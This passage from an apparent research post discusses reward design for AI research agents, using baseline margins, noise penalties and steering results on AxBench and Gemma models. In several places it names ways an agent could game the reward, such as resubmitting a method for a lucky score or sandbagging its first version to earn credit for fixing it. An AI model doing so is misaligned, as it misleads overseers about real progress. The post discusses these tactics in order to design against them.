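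One way to include the noise is to run the method and the best baseline n times on matching seeds, take the difference d each time, and pay only for what remains after a penalty:

R = mean(d) − 2 × sd(d) / √n.

Suppose three runs give differences of +0.04, +0.01 and −0.02. Their mean is +0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.03, so R is 0.01 − 0.035 = −0.025, and the agent receives no reward yet. If the evaluator pools all runs of the same method, the agent no longer benefits from resubmitting it in the hope of a lucky score. Without pooling, a strong baseline would give the agent more reason to resubmit, because most honest attempts would score below zero.

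Taking the highest baseline score introduces a small bias. If three baselines are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of them will look, on average, about 0.85 standard errors better than it is. If an agent tries 150 methods under the same conditions, its best will look about 2.6 standard errors better than it is, so it would appear to lead the best baseline by nearly two standard errors even if it were no better. The final comparison therefore needs fresh test data for both the winning method and the chosen baseline.

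No method can earn a reward larger than the gap between the best baseline's score and the maximum possible score. On DeepMind's harmful-intent test that gap was 0.001, so even a perfect detector would have earned almost nothing. On AxBench the gap is 0.060 for detection and 1.106 for steering, but the steering gap shrinks as models improve. Prompting scored 1.547 out of 2 on Gemma 3 27B, in a version of the test with longer answers. Once the gap is only a few times larger than the noise, the reward needs a harder test.

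Finally, the simple method must be able to meet the stated goal legitimately. A filter can do so if users are honest and reach the model only through an API, as Thaker and colleagues assume, but not if the company publishes the weights. The people who set the reward should write the goal down before any method runs, because after a loss one can always think of some property that the winner lacks.

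### Ideas that need time

The most serious objection is that a new idea usually starts out worse than a mature alternative, so a reward like this might cause it to be abandoned. In steering, for example, the trained vector in the original AxBench scored 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the prompt scored 1.075, so the reward would have been −1.051. The later RePS vector would have raised it to −0.183. In May 2026, *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reported a steering method that scored 1.120, for a reward of +0.045.

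They got there by studying the baseline. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt turned out to change the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method sets the strength for each token from the activation itself:

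h → h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b).

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how much steering each token gets. The best version applies this in every layer, and training makes the activations as similar as possible to those the prompt produces.

The new lead over prompting is small and somewhat uncertain. Heyman and Vandeputte copied the prompt's score from the AxBench paper without retuning the prompt. On the smaller Gemma model, their method scored 0.871 and the prompt 0.731, but the method's answers were noticeably less relevant to the question, and the retuned LoReFT had already scored 0.790 on that model. In a separate test of personality traits such as sycophancy, their best method beat prompting on all three models at equal coherence, by 1.0, 0.7 and 12.3 points.

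Still, an agent that saw −1.051 in the first hour and stopped would have missed all this. Retuning the vector showed that much of the early deficit came from poor tuning, which an agent can fix quickly. The rest took new ideas from several groups over more than a year, much longer than the 48 hours Chen and colleagues gave their agents.

A partial remedy is to keep the margin over the best baseline as the test of success but give some credit for progress. An agent could be rewarded for its improvement over the best published version of the same idea, so moving steering from −1.051 to −0.183 would earn +0.868. The starting point has to come from published work, because an agent that could set its own would submit a terrible first version and collect the reward for repairing it. Reports of progress should also give the margin over the best baseline, so that nobody mistakes a large improvement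 to a weak method for a useful result.

### Properties the strongest baseline lacks

A second objection is that the best-scoring baseline may be unsuitable for some uses. A linear probe needs labels, which may not exist. Users can easily override a prompt. Filters can become less effective as the number of things to forget grows; Thaker and colleagues found this with one of theirs.

If the property matters, the test should measure it. Wu, Yu and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 show the effect. The table gives the RePS vector's score minus the score of a prompt placed before the user's message.

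| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept | −0.256 | −0.278 |
| Suppressing a concept | −0.262 | −0.227 |
| Suppressing a rule while the user attacks the prompt | +0.443 | +0.459 |

The vector does worse than the prompt in ordinary use but clearly better under attack, so a company that worries about such attacks should use the last row as its reward. The advantage is less consistent on smaller models. On Gemma 2 9B, the vector scored 0.391 above the prompt at layer 20 but 0.043 below it at layer 31, although Wu, Yu and colleagues describe steering as more robust across all four models. The attack test left out fine-tuning, and adding it as a baseline could only lower these rewards.

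If a detector must work without labelled examples, the reward should not include a probe trained on such examples as a baseline. It should include other methods that work without labels, such as asking a language model or training a probe on examples from an unrelated setting. The same rule must also apply to the elaborate method. The SAE with feature selection in AxBench used the labelled training set, so it doesn't have the advantage of working without labels.

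Interpretability is harder to score directly. A reward could measure whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt. The baseline would be an explanation written from the text alone. Without such a test, researchers could defend any method that loses to a baseline by calling it more interpretable.

### Credit for adding to the baselines

A method may also be useful alongside a baseline without being able to replace it. The toolkit comparison that Kantamneni and colleagues designed can serve as a reward for this:

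R = S(best of the baselines and m) − S(best of the baselines),

where "best" means best on validation data and S is the score on separate test data. A method that helps on only a few data sets can earn something, because the toolkit uses it only where it looks best. A useless method earns about zero, or slightly less if validation sometimes picks it by mistake, as happened with SAE probes.

This formula selects one method at a time, so it does not reward two methods that work better together, such as the probe and classifier in Anthropic's production system. Rewarding such a combination requires running the new method together with the baseline.

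Heyman and Vandeputte did this for steering. They measured how often Gemma 2 9B followed IFEval's format instructions, which a program can check. The first row of the table shows the model without steering. When it doesn't see the instruction either, it follows the format only by chance.

| Steering | Without the instruction | With the instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 85.7% |
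| Same vector at every token, one layer | 13.4% | 91.5% |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 66.1% | 93.1% |
| Strength set per token, all layers | 71.9% | 87.6% |

All the steering in this table uses vectors trained to make correct answers more likely. The constant vector is nearly useless on its own, with a reward of −72.3 points measured against prompting. Combined with the prompt, it adds 5.8 points and hardly affects coherence. The method that scores best on its own adds only 1.9 points to the prompt and lowers coherence from 94.8 to 80.0. An agent rewarded for replacing the prompt would have preferred this method, even though it adds the least when combined with the prompt.

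Rewards for combinations also need a control. The steered model benefited from training examples that the prompt didn't use, and some of the gain might come from any second attempt to convey the instruction. A fair baseline would be the prompt plus an equally simple addition, such as a repetition of the instruction or a few solved examples.

### The cost of more baselines

Every extra baseline takes compute, sometimes a lot. Wu and colleagues had to limit full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights, to 20 of their 500 concepts per layer, and tested it only on the smaller model. *OpenUnlearning* attributes the lack of broad comparisons in unlearning partly to the work of reimplementing methods and adapting them to different tests. Its shared code removes much of that work, and similar shared code for steering or auditing would do the same.

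For most tasks, baselines add little compute, because each needs to run only once per model and test, and the evaluator can reuse its score for every method an agent submits. In Chen and colleagues' study, about 150 methods per failure trained for roughly 30 minutes each, which comes to about 75 GPU-hours per failure. Three fine-tuned baselines with ten settings each would add 15 GPU-hours, or a fifth more, and a prompt baseline would add only evaluation time. Matching the agents' whole search would take much more compute, though Chen and colleagues did something close to it for ordinary fine-tuning on sycophancy.

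Controls for claims about a mechanism take more work, since each new component needs its own random version. An evaluator can save these controls, and retraining, for methods that have already beaten the easier baselines. Few methods would get that far. None of the activation-based methods in the original AxBench beat prompting at steering on average, so that baseline alone would have eliminated all of them before these checks.
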